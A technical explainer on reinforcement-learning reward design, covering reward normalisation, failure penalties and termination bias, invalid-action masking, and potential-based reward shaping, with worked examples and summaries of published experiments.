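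Another option is to compress large values smoothly. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how this became the usual way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari games. Unlike clipping, it keeps large rewards distinguishable from small ones, but it can still change which choice looks best when outcomes are random. For example, a 50% chance of 9 is worth 4.5 on average, which is more than a certain 4. If the program averages square roots instead, the gamble is worth 1.5 and the certain reward is worth 2.

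### What normalisation changes

Dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. In the corridor with the pit, dividing by 11 changes the returns from 5 and −11 to about 0.45 and −1. Subtracting the same number from every reward, as a step penalty does, can change the best policy if the learner can affect the length of the episode.

In a task that never ends, subtracting the average reward is safe and can help a lot. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in such tasks. With γ = 0.99, this raises every value by 10,000, which makes the much smaller differences between states harder to learn. Average performance fell in 59 of 60 combinations of task and learning method. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward eliminated the harm.

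A large step penalty causes the same difficulty. In the Atari game Skiing, every step has a large negative reward, while a new network's estimates start near zero. Schaul and colleagues found that the average estimate could take 500 million frames of play to become accurate. Starting the network's estimates at the average return made learning faster. Optimistic initial values encourage exploration when the values are stored in a table, but when a network's estimates start much too high, correcting them can take up a large part of training.

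Normalising each episode separately is riskier. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) trains a program to decide which power lines to switch off when there is a danger of wildfire. Failures are rare but bring penalties far larger than the everyday costs, so the program subtracts the episode's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the episode's standard deviation.

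After this step, the rewards in every episode add up to zero, however many failures it had. The program can still learn which moments in an episode were worse than others, but the undiscounted total no longer shows whether the whole episode went well.

A common method for training language models samples a group of answers to each question and gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. Each answer's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 1. If only one is correct, its weight is about 3.9. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the ranking of answers to each question, but changes how much each question influences the model.

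*TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, found that these large weights made training unstable when a strict length limit left few correct answers. It divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so a question with a single correct answer has less effect.

*EasyPPO* (2026) rescales the errors of the network that estimates values. Questions whose returns varied more had been producing larger updates to this network. Dividing each question's error term by the standard deviation of its returns greatly reduced the imbalance. The rewards stay the same, so the value estimates keep their original meaning.

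## Penalties for invalid actions and forbidden states

A failure penalty is often the largest reward in a task, as in the power-line example. How large it needs to be depends on what happens after the mistake. Designers have four main options:

| Design | Example in a corridor or grid | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| An illegal move changes nothing and costs p | Bumping into a wall | Usually none if moves always succeed |
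| A mistake ends the episode and costs p | Falling into a pit | If p is too small, failing can be best |
| The learner can enter a forbidden state and leave it again, for a cost of p | Cutting across a flower bed | The learner crosses when that is cheaper than going round |
| A mask removes illegal actions from the choice | No "left" button in cell 0 | None, unless a removed action was useful |

### Illegal moves that change nothing

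Suppose moves always have the intended effect, every step gives a reward of −c, where c > 0, and V(s) is the best undiscounted return from state s. An illegal move adds a penalty p ≥ 0 and leaves the learner in s. Its return is then at most V(s) − c − p, which is less than V(s), so an illegal move is never optimal, even with p = 0. In the taxi task, raising the reward for an illegal pick-up from −10 to −1 would not change the best policy.

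With discounting, the return after an illegal move is −c − p + γV(s). This is less than V(s) as long as V(s) is greater than −(c + p)/(1 − γ), the return from repeating the illegal move forever. If the step penalty is the same for every move and the learner can reach the goal, the inequality holds even with p = 0.

When some steps carry larger penalties than others, repeating an invalid action can be better for the agent than reaching the goal. In Georgiev and colleagues' corridor with rising step penalties, the best policy at γ = 0.9 was to push against the wall forever. A penalty of more than about 0.143 per push would make walking to the goal better.

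The penalty therefore usually affects only learning, for example by widening the action gap. In cell 0 of the six-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the gap in value between moving right and bumping into the wall is 6.25 with a penalty of p = 5 and 1.25 with no penalty.

### When moves can slip

If moves sometimes go wrong, even a careful learner sometimes incurs the penalty, so p can change the best route. Suppose a route along a wall takes nine moves, and each attempt has a 10% chance of hitting the wall instead. On average, the learner needs ten attempts, one of which hits the wall. With c = 1 and no discounting, the expected total penalty is 10 + p. A 12-move route through the middle of the room, with no risk of hitting a wall, has a total penalty of 12, so it is better when p is above 2.

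Slips can also make an illegal move useful. In the textbook grid with a very small step penalty, the safest action beside the bad exit was to push against a wall until a slip moved the robot away. This takes five pushes on average, four of them bumps, so a penalty of p per bump adds 4p to the expected penalty for escaping. Masking moves into walls would remove this option.

A large penalty can even keep a robot away from the goal. Suppose a fall ends the episode, c = 1, G = 10 and γ = 0.9. The robot can:

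- cross a bridge to the goal in one move, with a 10% chance of falling, for an expected return of 8 − 0.1p;
- take a five-move detour with a 1% chance of falling on the last move, for an expected return of about 2.40 − 0.0066p;
- pace back and forth on safe ground forever, for a return of −10.

The bridge is the best route up to p = 60, and the detour is best between p = 60 and p = 1,890. Above 1,890, the robot's best policy is never to approach the goal, even though the detour would get it there 99% of the time.

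### Forbidden states that the learner can leave

If a learner can pass through a forbidden state, whether the best policy does so depends on the size of the penalty relative to the steps saved. Suppose each step carries a penalty c, and crossing one forbidden cell adds a penalty p but saves four steps. If moves never slip and rewards are not discounted, the best policy crosses the cell when p is below 4c and goes around it when p is above 4c. Raising p further does not change the best policy, because that policy already avoids the cell.

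A penalty for touching an obstacle gives an agent little reason to keep a safe distance from it. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) studied this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target behind two pillars. The arm couldn't sense the pillars, so it had to learn about them from the reward. It could pass through them, but it received a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside.

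During training, the pillars had a radius of 30 millimetres. The learned policies came within 9.6 millimetres of them on average, and reached the target without a collision 92.5% of the time. When Hao increased the radius to 55 millimetres without retraining, the success rate fell to 9.5%.

Raising the collision penalty from 5 to 10 increased the average clearance from 9.9 to 17.3 millimetres but did not reliably help. Only two of the ten policies trained with the higher penalty succeeded at least half the time with the largest pillars. Because the pillars drifted unpredictably by up to 15 millimetres, a high penalty gave the arm some incentive to keep its distance, but little incentive to stay farther away than that.

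A penalty that began 80 millimetres from the pillars worked far better, raising the clearance to 47.9 millimetres and the success rate with the largest pillars to 89.4%, though the path became about 19% longer. The penalty is meant to change the best policy, since it applies to closeness as well as contact.

Hao let the arm pass through the pillars because ending the episode at a collision had worked badly in preliminary runs, where the policy ended up colliding every time if there was no closeness penalty. This looks like termination bias, since the arm was penalized at nearly every step and a collision ended the episode.

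### How large a terminal penalty must be

With a constant step penalty c, a failure penalty of c/(1 − γ) was always enough. A similar bound works when rewards vary. Suppose that every other reward is between r_min and r_max, that r_min is negative, and that P is the total penalty on the move that fails. A run that never fails returns at least r_min/(1 − γ), so failing at once is worse if

P > −r_min/(1 − γ).

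With r_min = −1 and γ = 0.99, P must be above 100.

But failure may come some time after the mistake that caused it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. If failure is certain within H steps, the learner can collect at most r_max on each of those steps, and discounting reduces the penalty by a factor of γ^H. The doomed run then returns at most

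r_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − γ^H · P.

This is below the worst return of a safe run if

P > [r_max(1 − γ^H) − r_min] / [γ^H(1 − γ)].

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the required penalty grows quickly with the delay:

| Steps between mistake and failure | 0 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P must exceed about | 100 | 121 | 446 | 30,300 |

Thomas and colleagues apply a penalty C at every step after failure, which adds up to a discounted total of P = C/(1 − γ). Their program learns to predict the effects of actions, simulates runs of ten steps, and calculates C from the rewards received so far. On four simulated robots, it matched or beat the returns of several other safety methods, with far fewer failures.

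The formula is based on the worst case for safe runs, so a smaller penalty is often enough. In the corridor with the pit, with c = 6, G = 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound requires a total penalty of 60, or p = 54 on top of the step penalty, but walking to the goal is already better than jumping when p is just above 12.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure whenever it can, and that any larger penalty does the same. But if every route carries some risk, the penalty must outweigh differences in reward between routes with similar risks. If one route fails 2% of the time and another 1%, and the riskier one earns 5 more before penalties, the safer route is better only when the penalty is above 5/0.01 = 500.

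Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a general formula for undiscounted tasks. The reward for failing should be below

(r_min − r_max) · D/C.

D is the longest expected time to termination among policies that are certain to terminate. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of avoiding failure. In the corridor with the pit, C is 1. More randomness tends to reduce C, so the penalty needs to be larger.

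They claim that this threshold is exact, so that any weaker penalty makes the best policy unsafe. The corridor with the pit is a counterexample. With c = 1 and G = 10, rewards range from −1 to 9 and D is 5, so the formula requires a reward below −50 for falling. But even if the reward for falling is −1, the same as for an ordinary step, walking to the goal has a return of 5 and is the best policy. The formula is better treated as a cautious estimate.

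Their experiments still show the trade-off. They trained Q-learning on a grid with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's moves, and tried penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, while large ones slowed learning. They also tested a program that sets the penalty from the gap between its highest and lowest value estimates. As the moves became less reliable, it set larger penalties and learned longer, safer routes.

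Thomas and colleagues found a similar trade-off. With larger penalties, the program failed fewer times during training but took longer to learn to earn rewards. One likely reason is that a large penalty magnifies small errors. If the penalty is 10,000, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated chance of falling changes the value of an action by 10, as much as the goal bonus in the corridor. A very large penalty can also disrupt a neural network in the same way as a rare, very large bonus.

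### Correcting the value of a failed ending

Another option is to change the value that the learner assigns to the time after a failure. The usual value is zero, which is the source of termination bias. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, replaces the usual target with

r + γV(s′) − U.

V(s′) is the learner's estimate for the state in which the episode stopped, as if the episode had continued. U is a non-negative deduction. With γ = 0.99, U is about one eighth of the sum of |V(s′) − V(s)| and |r/(1 − γ) − V(s)|. If the situation was steady when the episode stopped, both differences are near zero, and so is U.

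For example, if r is −1 and both states have an estimated value of −50, the usual target for the last move is −1. The corrected target is about −56.7, so ending the episode no longer appears to be a way to avoid further negative reward.

Kobayashi tested this on a simulated pendulum with two joints, after subtracting 10 from every reward to make them all negative. Two learning methods that used the usual value of zero scored about 36 on the original scale. With the correction, they averaged about 6,000 and 8,100. The subtraction changed which policy was best, although Kobayashi describes it as harmless in that respect. A policy that balanced for the usual 1,000 steps could score about 9,360 on the original scale, but only −640 after the subtraction. Falling within a few steps loses far less than that, so the low-scoring learners had found a better policy for the modified reward.

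A real robot was trained to swing from a bar, and an episode ended if its motors drew too much current. The rewards were negative, so when ending the episode was given the usual value of zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible. Of the three methods tested, only the correction produced the intended swinging, although each method had only three training runs.

The correction applies to good and bad endings alike, so it can also make reaching a goal look worse. A designer who can label the endings should apply it only to failures.

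### Penalties compared with masking

The other way to prevent illegal moves is to remove them from the choice. A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a *logit*, and a function called *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b).

Here z_a is the score of action a, and the sum runs over all actions b. Four actions with equal scores each have a probability of 25%. If one of them is illegal, a mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. The illegal action's probability falls to practically zero, and each of the other three rises to 33%.

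In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved that the usual policy-gradient method still works with a mask that blocks invalid actions. They then ran an early controlled comparison of masks and penalties in a simple strategy game. The program earned 1 point when a worker collected a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base.

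At each step, the program had to select a map square containing a unit that it could command, and usually only two squares qualified. A random choice is therefore legal 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only about 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. The mask removed illegal choices of unit and of attack target, but not every other illegal command. The learning method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Each setting had four runs of 500,000 steps, which ended with these average scores:

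| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 16×16 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 |

A penalty of 0.01 worked well on the smallest map, but none of the penalties worked on the larger ones. Huang and Ontañón emphasise how long the penalised learners took to find their first reward. They write that on the 10×10 map it took 3.43% of training with a penalty of 0.01, compared with about 0.06% with a mask. But their results table lists 3.43% for a penalty of 1 and 1.57% for a penalty of 0.01. Masking was much faster in either case.

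Slow discovery cannot fully explain this, because these learners still had more than 95% of their training left after the first reward. By the end of training, nearly all the penalised learners had stopped selecting illegal units, but they collected hardly any resources. They could avoid the penalty by selecting a legal unit and giving it nothing useful to do. With a penalty of 1, an untrained learner on a large map loses almost 200 points in a 200-step episode, far more than the 40 it could earn by collecting resources.

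### How learning suppresses legal actions

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify another reason why training without a mask can fail. Some actions, such as opening a door, are illegal in almost every state but essential in a few. The learner makes such an action less likely in states where it has tried the action without success. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, the action also becomes less likely in front of a door the learner has not reached yet.

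Their analysis assumes that the score of action a in state s is φ(s) · w_a, where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state (its *features*) and w_a is a list of adjustable weights for the action. Suppose all the visited states have the same features, with φ(s) · φ(s) = 1, and the dot product of these features with those of the state at the door is 0.8. If training lowers the score for opening a door by 5 in the visited states, it also lowers that score by 4 at the door. If there are three actions and they were equally likely at first, the probability of opening the door is then at most e^(−4)/3, or about 0.6%.

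The theorem covers a state s* that the learner has not yet visited and an action a that is legal there but illegal in every visited state. It has two conditions:

- in every visited state, the illegal action is worse than the best legal one by some margin;
- the features of s* overlap with a weighted average of the features of the visited states.

If the policy starts with n equally likely actions, then after T updates

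π_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K)/n,

where K is the sum over all updates of

η · φ(s*) · E[π(a | s) · |A(s, a)| · φ(s)].

Here η is the learning rate and E is an average over visited states. A(s, a) is the *advantage* of the action, its expected return minus the policy's average return from that state. Each term in the sum is how much one update lowers the action's score at s*. The scores of the other actions rise by the same total amount, so the denominator in the softmax formula cannot fall below its starting value. The action's probability therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−K).

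An invalid action needs no explicit penalty, because wasting a step is already worse than taking a useful action. But a larger penalty makes the invalid action's advantage more negative, so, going by the formula, it should suppress the action faster.

The theorem does not prove Zabounidis and colleagues' claim that suppression grows exponentially with the number of training steps, T. As the action becomes rarer in visited states, each update lowers its score by less. In the simplest case, where all states have the same features and the margin stays constant, the action's probability falls only as about 1/T.

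Many policy-gradient methods add a bonus for randomness, weighted by β. The paper shows that this bonus keeps the action's probability at or above exp(−r_max/(β(1 − γ))). With a maximum reward of 1 and Huang and Ontañón's settings of β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this minimum is e^(−10,000), so the guarantee has no practical value. A larger β raises the minimum but also makes the policy choose bad actions more often.

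In the experiments, training without a mask to block illegal actions strongly suppressed some actions even where they were legal. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, an illegal action has no effect and no penalty. Without a mask, the probability of descending to the next floor where this was legal still fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps and recovered only once the learner visited ladders often enough. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%. In a dungeon task with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door when possible fell from 9% to below 0.1% without a mask.

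The final scores differed much less. After a billion steps of Craftax, the most capable of the three networks scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, while the simplest scored 26.9 without and 30.4 with. Suppression mainly delayed learning in these tests, though with less training the learner might never have recovered.

### How masking can fail

A program must apply the mask both when it chooses actions and when it calculates updates. Huang and Ontañón use the term *naive* masking for choosing actions with the mask but calculating the updates from the unmasked probabilities. Suppose three of four equally likely actions are legal and each gives a return of 1. The correct updates average to zero, because no legal action is better than another. The naive updates lower the illegal action's score by 0.25 on average, or raise it by 0.25 if each return is −1.

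In the strategy game, naive masking made the policy change far more between updates. On the largest map, the learner with naive masking needed 49% of the training to solve the task, compared with 18% with correct masking. But it did better on the smallest map, scoring 59.6 by also collecting resources on the far side.

Q-learning needs similar care because the mask must apply to the maximum in the update as well as to the choice of action. Suppose the corridor has c = 1, no goal bonus and no discounting, and the table starts at zero. A mask stops the learner from moving left in cell 0, so the entry for that move stays at zero. If the update includes this entry in max Q(s′, a′), cell 0 seems to have a value of 0, although its true value is −5. Moving left from cell 1 then has a Q-value of −1, while moving right has −3, so the greedy policy steps back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever.

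Masks can also cause numerical errors, but training without one can fail too. Kristensen and Burelli (2020), in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, trained PPO on a game in which the player taps groups of matching pieces. An illegal tap received a penalty of 0.5 and left the board unchanged. Without a mask, one learner improved for 400,000 steps and then collapsed, because it kept repeating the same illegal tap and filled its training data with nearly identical examples. Restarting the game every 100 steps prevented the collapse.

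With a mask, the scores rose quickly, but training broke down after about 1.5 million steps. The network had given an illegal action a probability of 100%, so masking it left every action with a probability of zero, and the rewards became undefined. Replacing the network's scores for illegal actions before calculating the probabilities, as Huang and Ontañón do, avoids this as long as the scores for legal actions remain finite.

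Kristensen and Burelli got better results by giving the network the mask as an extra input and leaving all actions available, even though their mask was occasionally wrong. Learning levelled off after 0.5 million steps instead of 4 million, and the program completed more levels than with any other method they tried.

A learner trained with a mask may also depend on it later. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. The drop was much worse in Craftax, where Zabounidis and colleagues' three networks had never had to learn when an action was legal. Without their masks, all three scored −0.9, the score a player would get for losing nine points of health and achieving nothing.

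One remedy is to train the network to predict which actions are legal while it learns to play with the correct mask. After training, its predictions can replace the mask. Most actions are illegal at any moment, and many prediction errors would not affect play, so training gives more weight to errors that would change the policy.

With predicted masks, the most capable network scored 43.2 in Craftax, but only 21.2 without the extra weighting for errors that matter. Training without any mask had produced 43.9, so the remedy did not improve the final score for a program that must eventually play without a correct mask. It did avoid the long period of suppression during training, but it requires correct information throughout training about which actions are legal.

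## Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Penalties and masks can keep a learner from making mistakes, but they don't lead it to the goal. Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily teach the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account, in which the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The program earned a reward on part of each circle and received no penalty on the rest.

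Klassen reproduces the problem with a short row of states. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. If each ordinary move towards the goal gets an extra reward of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Without discounting, the best policy is then to go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example of a football program that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

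In the row of states, subtracting an extra 3 from the reward for each step back solves the problem. A round trip then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added guidance.

### Potentials

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this fix into a general method, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives an extra reward of

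F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the row of states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 with γ = 1 give +3 for each step forward and −3 for each step back.

Adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the original rewards and transition probabilities. To see why, take a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

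The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second. The same happens for every other state along the way, which leaves only

γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term is zero if the run terminates in a state with zero potential. On an endless run, it shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is therefore also nearly optimal for the original one. Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually terminates.

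Potential-based shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action gap does not change. It can speed up learning by improving early estimates, but it cannot make the final values of good and bad actions easier to tell apart.

The formula needs the factor γ. If a designer leaves it out and the agent discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9 per step, a step that raises the potential by 3 adds 3, but the step back subtracts only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 after discounting. The agent then gains 0.3 from each round trip, before any other rewards.

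### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. Suppose that two endless runs from the same state collect added rewards of 5 and 3. If the second run earns 1 more than the first in original rewards, the first still earns 1 more in total, so the added rewards have changed which run is better. Added rewards are safe for all possible original rewards only if any two such runs collect the same amount of them.

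Guidance with this property must come from a potential. Let −Φ(s) be the total extra reward that every endless run from s collects. A run that first moves to s′ collects F, followed by the total from s′ one step later, so

−Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′), and therefore F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this with conservative forces in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. They show that the potential form is still necessary when the designer knows that some moves are impossible. They assume in their proof that, wherever two different states could come next, the learner might be able to choose between them.

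The condition is necessary for a guarantee that covers every task, but other rewards can still be harmless in particular tasks. A constant step penalty is harmless if all episodes have the same length, and a goal bonus is harmless in an undiscounted task where every run ends at the goal. To rely on either exception, the designer has to know that the task has the required property.

### What happens at the end of a run

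The proof requires the potential to be zero at termination. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a nonzero final potential makes the learner prefer the worse ending. From a state with zero potential, the learner can choose between two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. With γ = 0.9, these are 900 and 109, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward. It makes the same mistake for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

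With zero potential at both endings, the rewards are 0 and 100 again. When the episode ends, the learner loses any extra rewards it collected on the way to a high potential.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last move, but this does not work because the learner's return still includes any difference in potential between the states just before the two endings. Without discounting, there is one exception to the rule that endings must have zero potential. If every run is certain to end at a goal, all the goals can share the same non-zero potential, because this adds the same amount to every return.

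Grześ also sets the potential to zero when a time limit ends a run. This is correct if the learner counts nothing after the cut-off. A Q-learner that treats the cut-off as a truncation still adds the discounted value of the last state, s_N, so it should keep the potential too. Shaping lowers the value of s_N by Φ(s_N), which becomes γΦ(s_N) after discounting, and the γΦ(s_N) in the shaping reward offsets this. Setting the potential to zero would therefore introduce an error of γΦ(s_N).

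In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out a drawback of setting the potential to zero at the end of every run. If only reaching the goal gives a reward, all runs that miss it have the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), whether they stopped next to the goal or never left the start. For a simple policy-gradient method that compares whole runs from the same starting state, shaping then has no effect, because it lowers every return and their average by the same amount.

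Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep the potentials at the end of a run. This may change the best policy, so they use two learners. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. The other learns from the same experience with the original rewards, and supplies the final policy. This works with methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about the best actions while another policy chooses the actions taken. The potentials come from solving a simplified version of the task, such as a map that shows only which rooms connect.

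### A step penalty that changes nothing

A constant potential shows when a step penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. Let Φ be k in every non-terminal state and 0 at termination. The shaping reward is then γk − k = −(1 − γ)k for an ordinary move and −k for the last move. Setting k = c/(1 − γ) makes these −c and −c/(1 − γ), so a penalty of c per move leaves the best policy unchanged if the penalty for the last move is c/(1 − γ) instead.

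A step penalty of c is therefore neutral if the penalty for the last move of every episode is c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This is equivalent to continuing the penalty forever after the episode ends, so every episode has the same total discounted penalty.

In the corridor with a pit, take c = 6, G = 10, p = 10 and γ = 0.9. The returns from cell 0 are:

| Step penalty | Walk to the goal | Jump into the pit |
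|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | −10 |
| 6 for every move | −18.0 | −16 |
| 6 for every move, but 60 for the last one | −53.4 | −70 |

The ordinary penalty makes jumping the best choice. The neutral version restores the original difference of 16.6 in favour of walking to the goal.

Because the penalty of 60 also applies at the goal, only the discounting of the goal bonus still favours short routes. A designer who wants the step penalty itself to favour short routes has to accept some termination bias.

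Charging c/(1 − γ) at the end of an episode stops a constant step penalty of c from changing the best policy. This charge grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and no finite charge works without discounting.

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that Sun and colleagues omit this condition on episode endings when they treat adding a constant to every reward as equivalent to changing the learner's starting values.

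### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The link with starting values holds for every potential. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose table entries for each state s start higher by Φ(s). Both have the same experiences and the same learning rate. Each update moves an entry in proportion to its error, the difference between the new estimate and the old entry. With shaping, the error is

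r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Without shaping but with the higher entries, it is

r + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The two are equal, so the entries for a state s always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so a greedy or ε-greedy learner behaves identically in both cases.

If the learner stores its values in a table, a designer can therefore add the potentials to the starting values and leave the rewards unchanged. The equivalence also means that a bad potential can be as harmful as bad starting values. If the potential is equivalent to starting values that are too low, the learner may search as slowly as Koenig and Simmons's learner with no step penalty, even though the best policy has not changed.

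The ideal potential seems to be the optimal value of each state, V(s). The best actions then have an average shaped reward of zero, all others have less, and every state has a shaped value of zero. For a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and moves that succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues approximated V(s) by dividing the distance to the goal by −0.8, as Klassen explains. With this potential and no discounting, the shaped reward is 0.25 for a step towards the goal and −2.25 for a step away from it.

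But even using the exact values as potentials doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tried this with Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid. When the Q-values started at 1 or −1, the learner had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Q-values that start too high make the learner try every action, possibly many times, while those that start too low can keep it repeating a poor one. Starting at zero worked much better, but the best results came from a starting value that the paper gives as 0.01. It was probably −0.01, because the paper's explanation only works if the Q-values start just below zero, so that good actions rise above untried ones and bad actions fall below them.

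Wiewiora's proof covers only tables. A new neural network's outputs depend on random weights, so a designer can't easily set them to a chosen Φ. Training on one state also changes the outputs for others, which may weaken the guidance for a state before the learner first reaches it. Shaping rewards avoid both problems because the learner receives them on every visit. A designer can also add Φ(s) permanently to the network's output and train the network to supply the rest. The two errors above are then equal again, so this has the same effect as shaping.

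Potentials can also change during training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, 2025) uses the learner's current value estimates as the potential, so the designer doesn't need to know anything about the task. The method provably converges when the values are stored in a table, and it sped up training on Atari games.

### Matching the potential to the step reward

Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential to make the guidance more effective. When every entry in the table starts at q, the first update raises an entry only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)q. A good potential should therefore give moves towards the goal a shaped reward above this threshold and other moves a shaped reward below it.

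A step penalty can interfere with this. Suppose q is 0, the step penalty is 1, and the potentials range from 0 to 1. Moving towards the goal then earns at most −1 + γ, which is negative, so the first update lowers the entry for every move. The learner still explores, but it doesn't follow the guidance.

To correct for this, Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward for every ordinary move. If r is the usual step reward, the right choice is

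b = (1 − γ)q − r.

In the example, b is 1, which cancels the step penalty on ordinary moves. A move towards the goal then usually raises its entry on the first try, and a greedy learner repeats it. The step penalty sped up exploration earlier because it made the learner try everything systematically, which is useful when the learner has no guidance. With a reliable potential, it is faster to follow the first promising move.

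They tested this with Q-learning on a grid where the potential depended on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the learner found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the formula. With a penalty of 1 per step, runs with the matching b either succeeded very quickly or not at all. This happened because, with γ = 0.95 and q = 0, the correction lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by 20, so ending an episode in any way gives about 20 extra reward. The program treated the time limit of 250 steps as an ending, and some learners kept returning to a cell where a previous episode had run out of time. Treating the time limit as a truncation, and keeping the potential there, should prevent this.

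The results with a deep Q-network broadly matched the theory. In MountainCar, where every step gives a reward of -1, the potential was the car's speed. Only learners with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies. In a pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per step, learners with b at or below zero did better than learners without shaping, while those with a positive b failed almost completely.

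Discounting can also make the shaping reward penalize small improvements. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 100 to 101 has a shaping reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. If the potential is −100, standing still earns +1. The best policy remains the same, but the shaping rewards can mislead the agent early in training. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large relative to the current potential.

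### Rewards for subgoals

Many designers give a bonus for reaching a subgoal, such as picking up a key. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, study subgoals that a learner can reach only once per episode, so it cannot loop endlessly to collect the same bonus.

The analysis uses a planner that starts with all values at zero and updates every state in each round, and moves always have the intended effect. If only the goal is rewarded, value spreads back one step per round, so the planner needs as many rounds as there are steps from the start to the goal. If subgoals are also rewarded and every route passes through them in the same order, the planner needs only as many rounds as there are steps in the longest stretch between them. In one small maze, this reduced the number of rounds from eight to three. The resulting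 policy still takes the shortest route.

When different routes pass through different subgoals, subgoal bonuses can still help the planner find the goal sooner, but the policy may take a longer route to collect an extra bonus. Suppose the goal reward is 10 and γ is 0.95. A six-step route has a return of 7.7. An eight-step route that collects a bonus of 2 on the fourth move has a return of 8.7, so the policy that maximizes return takes the detour.

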